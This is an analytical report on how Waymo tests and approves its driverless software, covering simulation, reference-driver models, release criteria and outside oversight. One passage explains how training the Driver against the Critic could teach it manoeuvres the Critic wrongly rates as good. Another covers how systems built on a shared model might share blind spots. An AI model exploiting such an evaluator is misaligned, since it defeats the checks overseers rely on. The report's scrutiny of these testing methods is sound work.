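In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. With roughly one assistant for every 43 cars, they could have been driving only a small fraction of the fleet at once. In November 2025, Waymo announced that its remote assistance programme had passed an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. Neither the staffing figure nor the audit result shows how often cars request help, or how often the answer changes what they do. Even if requests are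 rare on average, many cars could need help at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that the industry struggles to win public trust partly because of how companies have presented the technology. People are still involved even though the driver's seat is empty, and Reimer thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about such limits. Waymo has been fairly open about its remote team, which it has described publicly since at least 2020. The team's involvement still matters for interpreting the crash record, because the record reflects the cars and the staff together and doesn't measure how safely the software would drive without staff to ask.

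### When conditions change inside the boundary

Most ODD attributes lack the sharp boundary that a map has. Fog thickens gradually and can be thicker at the bottom of a hill than at the top. The road can also change while every listed attribute stays within its range. A dry freeway with a 65-mile-per-hour limit may be open in the afternoon and full of workers at night. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that the cars keep meeting situations they have "no script to handle" as the service spreads.

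Adding another attribute to the list doesn't necessarily solve this. Waymo could exclude active construction zones from the ODD, but a car would then have to recognise the zones to stay out of them, and Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay out. According to The Washington Times (2026), the federal road-safety regulator said the cars may have either failed to recognise the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might have crossed the edge of its ODD even after correctly detecting it.

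Some limits can work without the car's perception. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) describes several of the closures as planned in advance. Waymo could in principle remove a closed stretch of road from the map for the night, just as it would for an emergency zone. It would need accurate, timely information from road agencies, and removing roads from the map wouldn't help when police slow traffic without warning, as they did on 6 November, when a Waymo tried to pass patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

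Waymo handles unforeseen changes by monitoring the fleet and suspending service where necessary. On-call engineers can restrict some or all of the cars at any hour. Favarò and colleagues write that a single event can be enough to block a release or restrict one already in service, and that both have happened. A taxi company can restrict its cars much more easily than a manufacturer that has sold its cars to the public, because the taxi company still controls every vehicle.

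This response was slow on the freeways. One Waymo entered a closed construction zone in the Phoenix area on 11 April 2026, and five more such entries followed on 19 April. Seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide only after that, more than five weeks after the first entry. It made changes and gradually resumed the rides in July, but three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November. The DMV's spokesperson told KQED that the danger was that cars repeatedly entered zones where workers and equipment were present (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo says the November entries caused no collisions or injuries.

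Monitoring can therefore limit how long a fault lasts, but it detects the fault only after some failures have happened, and people may be standing in the road when they do. A cap on freeway miles after July would have meant the cars encountered fewer closures before Waymo knew whether its repair worked. Waymo has not said whether it set a cap.

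## Testing the car against human reference drivers and in simulation

Before a software release carries passengers, Waymo tests it in thousands of staged emergencies to look for dangerous faults. Serious conflicts are too rare for ordinary test driving to produce enough of them. No driver could avoid every crash that somebody else starts, so Waymo compares the software with a computer model of an attentive human in the same emergency.

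### Staging an emergency

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tested its software before it began driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The method measures how well the car responds to conflicts, but only those that another road user starts, for example by running a red light.

Engineers first list possible conflicts by combining types of road user, positions, manoeuvres and traffic signals. They check the list against police crash records, video from ordinary drivers' cars and recordings from Waymo's own fleet. For San Francisco, they started with the scenarios they had used in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and looked for differences between the two places. Compared with Chandler, crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco, and people on scooters and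 skateboards came close to the car at speed 17 times as often. So the engineers added scenarios such as a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd, or somebody jumping from the back of a double-parked lorry.

Test staff then act out many of the conflicts on a closed track, using mannequins where a person could get hurt, while a car records the scene with its sensors. Engineers can later change the speeds and positions of the other road users to make the conflict more urgent. They generate the sensor data artificially for scenarios that are too fast or impractical to stage, such as those with trams. The new software and the model of the attentive human each drive through all the scenarios in simulation.

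Waymo compares the car with the model within 35 groups of similar conflicts, and across all conflicts with vehicles and all those with pedestrians and cyclists. Grouping the conflicts keeps good results with cars from hiding bad results with cyclists. In each group, the car must have no more collisions than the model and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. The threshold for "likely" is a 5% chance of serious injury when two vehicles collide, 1.5% for a child on foot, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

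The San Francisco and Phoenix evaluation used more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with pedestrians or cyclists, and the software passed. Kusano and colleagues don't report how many collisions the software had or how narrowly it passed in any group.

The engineers concentrate on scenarios of medium difficulty, because a scenario in which the human model always or never crashes doesn't help them tell a good response from a poor one. This is a sensible way to compare reactions, but it is unlikely to catch a car that fails in an easy situation, such as by not seeing a parked trailer. Waymo relies on other tests to catch those failures, and it handles sensor failures separately.

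### The driver who never looks away

Waymo calls its model of an attentive human driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The modeled driver is never drunk or tired and never glances at a phone, so NIEON is a higher standard than the average driver.

To set NIEON's response time, people mark when a situation starts to depart from what a driver would expect and when the danger has become clear. The time between the two is the ramp-up time. The response time is *a* + *b* × (ramp-up time). Engineers fit *a* and *b* to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which the drivers had their eyes on the road. NIEON therefore responds faster to a car that suddenly swerves across the lane than to one that drifts. Waymo uses a lower *a*, which makes the standard stricter, for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

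NIEON then brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, either in a straight line or while swerving left or right. Waymo simulates all three and keeps the best outcome, which gives NIEON an advantage over a person, who has to choose without knowing how each would turn out. The response time matters a great deal because, at 15 metres per second, reacting half a second later adds 7.5 metres to the stopping distance.

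One large gap in the comparison is that it doesn't test how safely the Waymo was driving before the conflict. NIEON starts with the speed and position the Waymo had when the conflict began. This isolates the car's reactions from the rest of its driving, but if the Waymo approached a school crossing too fast, NIEON would too.

One test result shows how this can matter. A new software version had more simulated collisions with crossing pedestrians than the previous version, because it braked earlier and harder where the old one had braked lightly and passed close by. But the change also altered the situation NIEON started from. Measured against NIEON, the new version was only one collision worse and still passed. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes. Waymo may well have been right, but the pass mark couldn't settle that judgement about driving style.

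The same gap affects Waymo's claims about real crashes. According to a news report, *Waymo Says It Built A Better Benchmark For Comparing Robotaxis To Humans*, Waymo used its older model to argue that an attentive human would probably have hit a child in Santa Monica at a higher speed than its car did. If Waymo ran that comparison in the usual way, it considered only braking after the child appeared, not whether a careful driver would already have been going slower.

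### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues studied the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know Waymo would use the results, reconstructed the 91 crashes for which it had enough information. The researchers then removed crashes on roads the cars didn't use at the time and crashes involving vehicles unlike Waymo's, which left 72. They replaced one of the original drivers with the simulated Waymo Driver. Where both vehicles were suitable, they ran the crash twice, once with the Waymo Driver in each vehicle, for a total of 91 simulations.

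The initiator is the road user whose surprising action started the conflict, and the responder is the one who had to react.

| Waymo's role | Simulations | Avoided without an emergency manoeuvre | Avoided with one | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 20 | 12 | 7 |

The car avoided 100% of the crashes in the initiator's role and 82% in the responder's. In three of its seven collisions, it was hit from behind and could do little. Waymo (2021) reported that the car avoided or mitigated every crash except those three.

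The 100% result is less impressive than it sounds because the simulated car drove as its software normally would, so it didn't repeat the speeding or red-light running that had started the original crash. The result confirms that the software obeyed the rules in 52 situations where a person had not, which is useful to know because many of the original drivers were impaired. It can't show that the car never starts a crash.

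A collection of human crashes also contains only situations in which people failed. If people easily handle a situation that the car handles badly, there may be no human crash to reconstruct. For instance, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones in 2026. The Chandler set could not have revealed that problem, partly because it excluded freeways. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that driverless cars may get into kinds of conflicts that human drivers don't.

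The responder simulations are better evidence of skill, because the car had to cope with someone else's mistake. A follow-up that Waymo released in 2022, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), tested NIEON in the 16 conflicts that had required an emergency manoeuvre. The Waymo Driver avoided 12 collisions and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

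A difference of two collisions is weak evidence. In two conflicts only one driver crashed, and if the drivers were equally good, there would be a one in four chance of that driver being NIEON both times. But in all six conflicts where at least one of them crashed, the Waymo Driver had the lower injury risk, which would happen by luck once in 64 times. All six began with another vehicle turning left across its path, and the Waymo Driver did better mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of them, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

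In one of the six, NIEON's injury risk was slightly higher than in the original crash. The human had been driving just below the speed limit, while NIEON used the Waymo's speed, which was at the limit.

These simulations show that a particular version of the software would probably have avoided particular crashes, if the reconstructions were accurate. Each crash had only one reconstruction, and most left out uninvolved traffic, so the next lane would usually have been empty if the car swerved into it.

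### The Reference Driver

In June 2026, Waymo introduced a successor to NIEON called the Reference Driver (ReD), built with Delft University of Technology. Unlike NIEON, which reacts once and carries out a fixed manoeuvre, ReD continuously monitors the situation and can change its plan as the situation develops. Waymo (2026) says ReD can also model what a competent driver does to stay out of a conflict, which NIEON does not model. Waymo uses ReD to assess how well its cars avoid crashes and has released the research code for non-commercial use.

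Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how the model works. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience according to which people act so as to keep surprise low. Suppose an oncoming car begins to cross into the driver's lane. The model goes through the following steps many times during the encounter:

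1. It estimates the other car's position and speed from how large the car looks and how fast that size is growing. It can't detect growth below a certain threshold, so it notices distant changes late, as people do.
2. It imagines many paths the other car might take, favouring those that obey traffic rules. Once the other driver breaks a rule, it gives more weight to paths that break rules.
3. It scores its current plan against what a driver wants, such as avoiding a collision, staying in lane, keeping up speed and not braking harshly. A bad score counts as surprise, which accumulates.
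4. When the accumulated surprise reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and picks the one with the best expected outcome, including any benefit from learning more about the situation.

In one simulation, the car ahead braked suddenly. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to change its plan, and 0.2 seconds to move its foot from one pedal to the other, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

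Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand, using two kinds of conflict. In one, a car ahead brakes, and the model's response times followed the pattern in earlier studies of human drivers. In the other, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane, and the researchers compared the model with people in a driving simulator in Leeds. When that car crossed at a medium angle, most of the people crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. The model matched people's typical response times but did not reproduce some of the differences in how quickly they steered.

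The stronger test was a third conflict, which the researchers had not used to set the model's parameters. A car on a side road turned right into the driver's path without giving way. For each of two versions of this conflict, the researchers compared 96 runs of the model with the first responses of 26 people in a Canadian simulator. Like the people, the model usually avoided a collision when the car pulled out from a standstill, but often hit the car when it came round the corner without stopping. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the people's.

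This is good evidence that ReD reacts like a person to one misbehaving car, but it doesn't show how well ReD anticipates trouble, because in all three conflicts something had already gone wrong. According to the paper, the present method may not scale well to complex scenes before a conflict. ReD also doesn't account for other road users reacting to it, and it lacks the perceptual cues for somebody stepping into the road from the side. So the published validation doesn't yet cover a case like Santa Monica, where the question is how fast a careful driver would have approached a child who might step out.

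Waymo says ReD is fully automated and could run on thousands of scenarios, whereas NIEON needs people to mark when each danger begins. But in the published version, the researchers specified by hand which traffic rules mattered in each scenario.

A more realistic model can also set a lower standard for the car to meet. When the researchers let ReD consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate in the medium-angle conflict fell from 82% to 52%. They kept the smaller number of plans because people crash there too. A car that crashed in 82% of such encounters would therefore match ReD, although a machine could presumably do much better. Waymo didn't state in its announcement what margin over ReD it requires.

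### Why a recording can mislead

Waymo can test new software on its enormous store of recorded driving, but in a simple replay the other drivers don't react when the new software does something different from the old. This can make careful driving look unsafe. Suppose the new software brakes for a pedestrian whom the old version drove past. The driver behind would probably have braked too, but in the replay that driver carries on and hits the Waymo. Simple replay can also make aggressive driving look safe, which is more dangerous. If a driver in the recording gave way to a cautious Waymo, that driver will also give way to a new version that barges into the gap.

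In closed-loop simulation, the other road users react to what the tested car does. This removes the error caused by road users who don't react, but it introduces another when the simulated people don't behave like real ones. If they brake sooner than real people would, the car will seem safer than it is.

Waymo reduces this problem by simulating only short stretches. When a test specialist takes over from the software, engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise. Waymo considers these simulations highly credible because the software was driving until the takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports the simulated contacts alongside real ones. Of the 47 contacts across 6.1 million miles in 2019, 29 happened only in simulation, so more than half of them depended on predictions of what the car and the people around it would have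 done.

Sensor recordings are also difficult to reuse in simulation because they show the street only from where the car was. Software can reconstruct the scene in three dimensions and render it from a new position, but the picture breaks down if the simulated car goes far from the original route.

### The World Model and the Critic

In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator that generates the missing views instead of reconstructing them. The Waymo World Model adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge range of videos to generate interactive scenes. Waymo says its model produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control it by steering the simulated car, rearranging roads and traffic, or describing the weather or the whole scene in words. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected.

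Because Genie learned from videos unrelated to Waymo, the World Model can generate events the fleet has never encountered. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road. But the rarer the event, the harder it is to check the simulation. Videos show elephants but contain no lidar measurements of them, so the model has to infer what the lidar would return, and Waymo may have no real recording to compare with the result. Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely the car's behaviour in generated scenes matches its behaviour on the road. Such scenes are probably most useful for finding faults that engineers can then investigate, because a success in simulation proves little if the scene was wrong.

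People can't watch all the driving at this scale, so Waymo uses a third system, the Critic, to go through driving logs and flag poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour and trains the Driver on them. Waymo tests the new version in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. Waymo also uses the Simulator and Critic to train the Driver directly through reinforcement learning.

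The Critic can detect errors that a count of collisions would miss, such as driving between the cones of a closed lane without hitting anything. However, training the Driver to score well with the Critic makes the Critic less useful as a test. If the Critic wrongly rates a manoeuvre as good, training will tend to produce more of that manoeuvre, and the Critic will not flag it.

### Whether simulated results match real ones

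Waymo checks its collision avoidance simulations by repeating about 70 scenarios on a test track before each new driverless service. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one, which means it slowed no sooner. These rules make the simulation more likely to understate the car's ability to avoid collisions than to overstate it. But the track tests use soft pedestrian and cyclist mannequins, because hitting a real car would be dangerous, so they don't directly check the simulated conflicts between vehicles, which made up 52% of the San Francisco and Phoenix evaluation.

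Kusano and colleagues also ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, and a group's score rarely changed by more than 1.5% of its scenarios. This shows that the simulator is consistent, though it could still be inaccurate.

Even a perfect simulator wouldn't turn these tests into a crash rate. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives a calculation that multiplies how often each scenario occurs by the probability of a crash and by the harm a crash would do, then adds up the results for all scenarios in the ODD. Leaving out the harm gives the crash rate.

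A crash rate depends on how often each kind of conflict happens, as well as how often the car fails to avoid a crash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody runs a red light in front of the car 10 times per million miles, and the car crashes in 5% of those cases. Pedestrians step out in front of it 100 times per million miles, and it hits 0.5% of them. Each kind of conflict then causes half a crash per million miles, for a total of one. If people run red lights three times as often as the engineers think, the total is two, even though the test results are the same. Waymo's collision avoidance scenarios don't include these frequencies, and Kusano and colleagues say they aren't trying to estimate a crash rate.

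Waymo responds that it doesn't rely on these tests alone. It estimates crash rates separately, partly by simulating what would have happened if test specialists had not taken over. Waymo (2022) adds that it compares each result with those of earlier software versions. That comparison is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because a simulator error that affects both versions equally won't change which one does better.

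### Estimating what the tests have missed

Before the San Francisco and Phoenix launch, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions from supervised test drives in which someone else had started the conflict. Its scenario library had no equivalent for 106 of them. Nearly half of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added scenarios to cover the gaps. Kusano and colleagues see the exercise as evidence that the library already covered most conflicts, but it also shows that a library built from years of driving and crash data had missed a quarter of those reviewed.

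Good–Turing estimation can indicate how much was still missing after the additions. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. This works because, if you remove one observation, the rest lack its kind only if that kind occurred once. The share of such observations therefore indicates roughly how often a new observation will be of an unseen kind.

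Kusano and colleagues don't say how many of the 106 were one-offs. If the 46 involving parking spaces and driveways resembled one another and the other 60 were all different, the estimate would be that about 14% of future conflicts (60 out of 419) will still be of a new kind. If most of the 60 also fell into groups of similar conflicts, the estimate would be far lower. The car might handle a new kind of conflict well, but Waymo would not have tested it.

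A developer who keeps checking such an estimate and stops testing when it looks good will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of a new kind of failure, and the bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. The developer chooses a tolerable probability and a confidence level, then tests until the bound falls below that probability. The researchers demonstrated the method on records of AI coding agents, and it could in principle apply to cars.

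As a rule of thumb, if the cars drive about 3 million miles without a new kind of failure, we can be 95% confident that such failures happen less than once per million miles. At the fleet's present mileage, a rate just under that could still mean nearly six failures a week. The estimate also doesn't measure how bad the failures would be.

Such estimates assume that test conditions resemble those in service. Miles driven in Chandler provide little evidence about how the car handles crowds, which are 50 times as common in San Francisco, and a major software update can introduce failures that earlier miles could not have revealed. Li and colleagues extend their method to tests that sample tasks differently from real use, but reweighting old data cannot add situations that never occurred in it. Unlike Good–Turing, *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) also counts situations with too few examples to judge,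 which would suit a car that has encountered a flooded road only twice.

The industry appears to be expected to make such an estimate. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes a requirement that developers show "with sufficient confidence" that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. Waymo searches for unknown scenarios by simulating new software on large volumes of recorded driving, generating difficult scenes and analysing hazards. These methods find more such scenarios but don't by themselves show how many remain.

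### Whether the three systems can share a blind spot

The Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo presents this as an advantage because improving the shared model can benefit all three, but a weakness in that model could also spread to them.

If the Foundation Model represents police hand signals poorly, the Driver may pull away from an officer with a raised hand. The Simulator may generate officers whose gestures are vague or unrelated to the traffic, so the Driver gets little useful practice. The Critic may not flag the mistake when it reviews the log. Every score would then look good, and more simulation would only add to the false confidence. No public evidence shows that this caused the hand-signal fault for which Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026, but it is the kind of fault one would expect if all three models shared a weakness.

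However, Waymo trains each of the three systems for a different task, and the Critic's task is in some respects easier than the Driver's. The Critic doesn't have to work in real time, and its logs can include what happened next, such as the officer jumping back. The World Model also draws on what Genie learned from data outside the fleet.

Some of Waymo's tests avoid the problem more thoroughly. In simulation, geometry determines whether two vehicles overlap, and NIEON's reactions come from a formula fitted to human drivers. Track tests use real people and mannequins. These checks are strongest for collisions, so a shared blind spot is more worrying for mistakes that usually don't cause a collision, like entering a closed lane.

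Waymo doesn't directly address this objection in its posts. Its closest reply is the separate validation layer in the car, but that layer seems to use at least some of the same perception. Driving on public roads is a further check, because police officers, passengers and construction crews can notice a mistake that all three systems missed.

Waymo has not published how often the Critic misses mistakes, but it could measure this by collecting mistakes that people reported independently and checking how many the Critic had also flagged. If the Critic had missed 30 out of 100, Waymo would know that a clean verdict was much less reliable than it seemed, and could look at what the 30 had in common. Li and colleagues' method similarly allows for errors by automated judges, combining their verdicts with a smaller number of reliable ones.

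## How Waymo decides that a software release is safe enough

Waymo gathers a great deal of evidence about a new release from tests and simulations, but somebody still has to decide whether the release is good enough to carry passengers. Favarò and colleagues' 2025 paper on approvals lists twelve criteria for that decision and describes who makes it. The criteria cover more than driving, because a taxi can also hurt people if a sensor is badly placed or a hacker gets into its computer.

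### Three layers of hazard

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards are part of the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot caused by sensor placement. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to other road users. Operational hazards come from running a service in public, such as a malicious person getting into a car.

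The layers overlap, and Waymo can reduce a hazard in one layer with a measure in another. For example, a dirty sensor is a problem with the vehicle. Waymo could fit a cleaning system, program the car to slow down when it can't see well, or have depot staff check the sensors before each shift.

### The twelve criteria

The criteria fall roughly into three groups: the engineering, the driving, and the handling of known faults.

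| Group | Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Whether engineers have analysed what could go wrong and dealt with the risks above target |
| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| | Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements, and how risky any unmet ones are |
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | How well the car responds to conflicts that others start, compared with a model such as NIEON |
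| | Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving, and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| | Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic rules |
| | Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High-severity assessment | How the car performs in situations likely to cause serious injury |
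| Known faults | Conservative severity estimates | How much harm each bug could plausibly do at worst |
| | Risk management | Whether staff resolve risks above "very low" on time |
| | Field safety | Whether monitoring can catch new risks in service and stop the cars if necessary |

Some of these criteria measure Waymo's work rather than the car. One measure for system safety is the share of planned analyses that engineers have completed. This is weaker evidence than a good driving result, because a completed analysis can still miss a hazard. But Waymo can learn little about hackers or rare hardware faults from driving tests, so it has to rely more on analysis for those.

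The conservative estimates stop Waymo from dismissing a fault just because it happened to do no harm. For example, if a car clips a plastic cone at low speed, engineers should consider what the same bug could do to a road worker.

### Predicting a crash rate

Waymo predicts collision risk from real collisions and near-collisions in testing and past service, together with ones it simulates from old recordings and from moments when a specialist took over driving. Waymo wrote in 2020 that it modelled other people's reactions both as a single typical response and as a range of possible responses. It then estimates how severe each simulated collision would have been.

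In an invented example, a new release drives a million supervised miles. It has two minor collisions, and specialists take over in 20 other situations that might have ended in a collision. If the simulated car collides in 40% of those situations, the eight added collisions bring the predicted rate to ten per million miles. If each collision has a 5% chance of injuring someone, the predicted rate of injury crashes is 0.5 per million miles. Nobody was hurt during the test, so this figure depends on the models of human reactions and injuries.

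The predictions are least certain for the worst outcomes. If each of the ten collisions had a 0.5% chance of causing a serious injury, the rate would be 0.05 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21. But two moderate modelling errors could remove most of this apparent advantage. If the car would really have collided in 80% of the takeovers, and each collision had a 1% chance of causing a serious injury, the rate would be 0.18.

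Before approving a release, Waymo therefore considers the predicted rate, how confident it is in the gap between the car and human drivers, and how the car behaves in particular types of interaction. It also compares the prediction with those for earlier releases and tries to link any improvement to specific engineering work. This check is sensible because an improvement that nobody can explain may come from luck or a fault in the simulator.

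### Looking for the worst crashes

A rare but deadly flaw can go unnoticed in a predicted crash rate. Suppose a release would drive at full speed into an overturned lorry, but would meet one only once in 20 million miles. The flaw would raise the predicted rate from 10 collisions per million miles to only 10.05.

In the high-severity assessment, engineers look for such cases directly. They list situations that could foreseeably cause serious injuries, sort them by type of conflict, and check whether the tests cover them. They then predict whether the car would crash in each situation and whether it would have contributed to the crash. Unlike collision avoidance testing, this assessment can also include conflicts that the car itself starts.

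Waymo also has to judge how many dangerous situations are missing from its list. One indicator is how often engineers still find new ones. If they found 12 in one round of searching, 5 in the next and 1 in the third, the list would look nearly complete. But they would also find fewer if they kept searching in the same places. Favarò and colleagues describe this part of the assessment as qualitative.

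### Why the decision rests on judgement

Waymo doesn't combine the twelve results into one score. Favarò and colleagues write that a full numerical sum of risks from such different sources "is not currently achievable". A crash rate, a count of unresolved faults and the chance of a cyberattack have no obvious common unit. The criteria also overlap. A predicted collision with a cyclist could count under at least three of them, so adding the results would count some risks more than once.

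UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, highly recommends summing the risks, as Koopman and Widen point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Even a rough total would show whether many individually acceptable risks add up to an unacceptable one. Waymo's predicted collision rate gives part of this total, but it can't include every hazard.

At Waymo, no criterion formally outranks the others, although some can carry more weight in practice. New criteria often start as background information and become part of the formal review later. Experts consider the results together and form an overall judgement. They can notice that three slightly disappointing results point to the same flaw, which a total score might hide. They could also talk themselves into approving a release, and outsiders couldn't repeat their reasoning to check it.

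Waymo guards against this by setting or reconfirming the targets before each evaluation. In 2023, Favarò and colleagues wrote that missing a target would delay approval. The 2025 paper seems less strict, since it describes an unreasonable level of risk as "seldom associated with a single failing indicator". A release could apparently miss a target and still go ahead if the other evidence were strong.

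### Who decides

Each method has an expert owner who runs it, recommends targets and reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, approves both the targets and the release. It also sets the pace of the rollout and the limits on miles and places.

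This structure makes particular people accountable and gives the final decision to people more senior than the engineers who built the software. But the same board approves both the standard and the release, and some of its members are presumably responsible for the company's growth.

Managers use the release review to decide whether a release meets the criteria, and Waymo uses the safety case to argue that a release which meets them is safe enough. It argues that each criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the software meets it. It sets out the argument in a table, with columns for the evidence, its limitations, and the alternatives Waymo rejected and why.

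The last two columns are meant to counter confirmation bias. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases because the people who write them tend to collect evidence for a conclusion they already hold. Waymo puts certified safety experts who neither developed nor ran the methods in charge of the writing. The method owners check the description for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias.

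This is better than having the owners defend their own work, but the reviewers all work at Waymo. An outsider might question an assumption that everyone there shares. Favarò and colleagues explain how Waymo builds its safety case but don't publish the case itself, and they acknowledge that a well-made argument doesn't guarantee a good driving system.

### The missing numbers

The 2025 paper contains no numerical targets. In the high-severity assessment, for example, engineers prioritise situations that make up more than "X%" of a group, but the paper gives no value for X. Favarò and colleagues say the industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure, and then on minimum benchmarks.

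Waymo has published its pass mark for collision avoidance testing but not for most of its other criteria, so outsiders can judge its method but have to trust that most of the pass marks are strict. Another company could adopt all twelve criteria, set lax pass marks and truthfully say that it followed Waymo's process.

The threshold for "safe enough" is partly a moral question. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Waymo's experts know far more than the public about how its cars fail, but that doesn't give them special authority over how much risk a pedestrian should have to accept.

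### Koopman's objection to averages

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that a lower crash rate is necessary but not enough. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that driverless cars replace all human drivers and cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 are children hit in school-zone crossings by speeding cars that have just run red lights. He expects that the public would not accept this.

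In a second example, passengers in driverless cars face no risk of death, but pedestrians die three times as often as before. About 7,500 pedestrians died on US roads in 2022, so total road deaths would fall from about 40,000 to roughly 22,500. Pedestrians would bear a much higher risk so that passengers could be safer.

The objection also concerns careless driving. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that courts judge a driver's conduct in the particular case. Someone who runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash is guilty even after 40 years with a perfect record. The paper argues that a computer driver that halves road deaths shouldn't be excused for negligent driving either.

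Koopman instead proposes several requirements that a car must meet separately, so good results on one can't make up for failing another. The car should be at least as safe as comparable human-driven cars overall, without substantially increasing the risk to any identifiable group. It should obey traffic rules unless there is a good reason not to, and should never drive in a way that could make a human driver lose their licence.

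Waymo's criteria address much of this. Favarò and colleagues agree that averages aren't enough and say Waymo needs to judge individual events too. The rules-of-the-road criterion covers careless driving, and the one for vulnerable road users would probably reveal a tripling of pedestrian deaths. The criteria also go beyond the usual regulatory test for unreasonable risk. Koopman criticises that test because it relies on finding specific defects. A fleet that drove like an average 18-year-old might have no such defect, but Waymo's predicted collision rate should reveal the risk.

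Waymo's approach still has gaps. The criterion for vulnerable road users doesn't explicitly require that no group be worse off than with human drivers. It also covers a broad category, so fewer collisions with cyclists could hide more collisions with road workers unless reviewers examined each group separately. And because Waymo has no formal rule that every criterion must pass, its experts may be able to make the kind of trade-off that Koopman rejects.

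In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones on freeways, although Waymo already had a criterion for obeying traffic rules. Waymo may have predicted the failure rate wrongly, which would be a failure of testing, or predicted it correctly and accepted it, which would be a failure of judgement. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing Waymo's predictions and targets.

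If researchers applied Koopman's proposal to 40 groups of road users, two would on average look worse off by chance at the usual 5% threshold, even if the cars were no more dangerous to anyone. So someone has to decide which groups count and how large an increase in risk matters. Koopman wants the people affected to have a say but doesn't explain how to settle disagreements. The examples also rely heavily on what the public would accept. If people rejected a technology that saves 30,000 lives a year, that alone wouldn't show they were right to. The stronger argument is that pedestrians never agreed to take on more risk for passengers' benefit.

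### Who checks from outside

No federal agency has to approve a car before it goes on American roads. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and regulators can audit them afterwards. In Europe, independent parties carry out acceptance tests before a government issues a certificate. The American standards cover things like rear-view cameras and crash protection, but include few rules on how an automated system should drive.

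The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, mostly acts after something has gone wrong. It can investigate a pattern of dangerous failures and require a recall. According to Koopman and Widen, it has not historically considered a vehicle's overall safety record in these decisions. A low crash rate therefore doesn't protect Waymo from a recall.

California has more direct control through its permits, but its regulators depend on companies to tell them what happened in a crash. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo. The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the incident.

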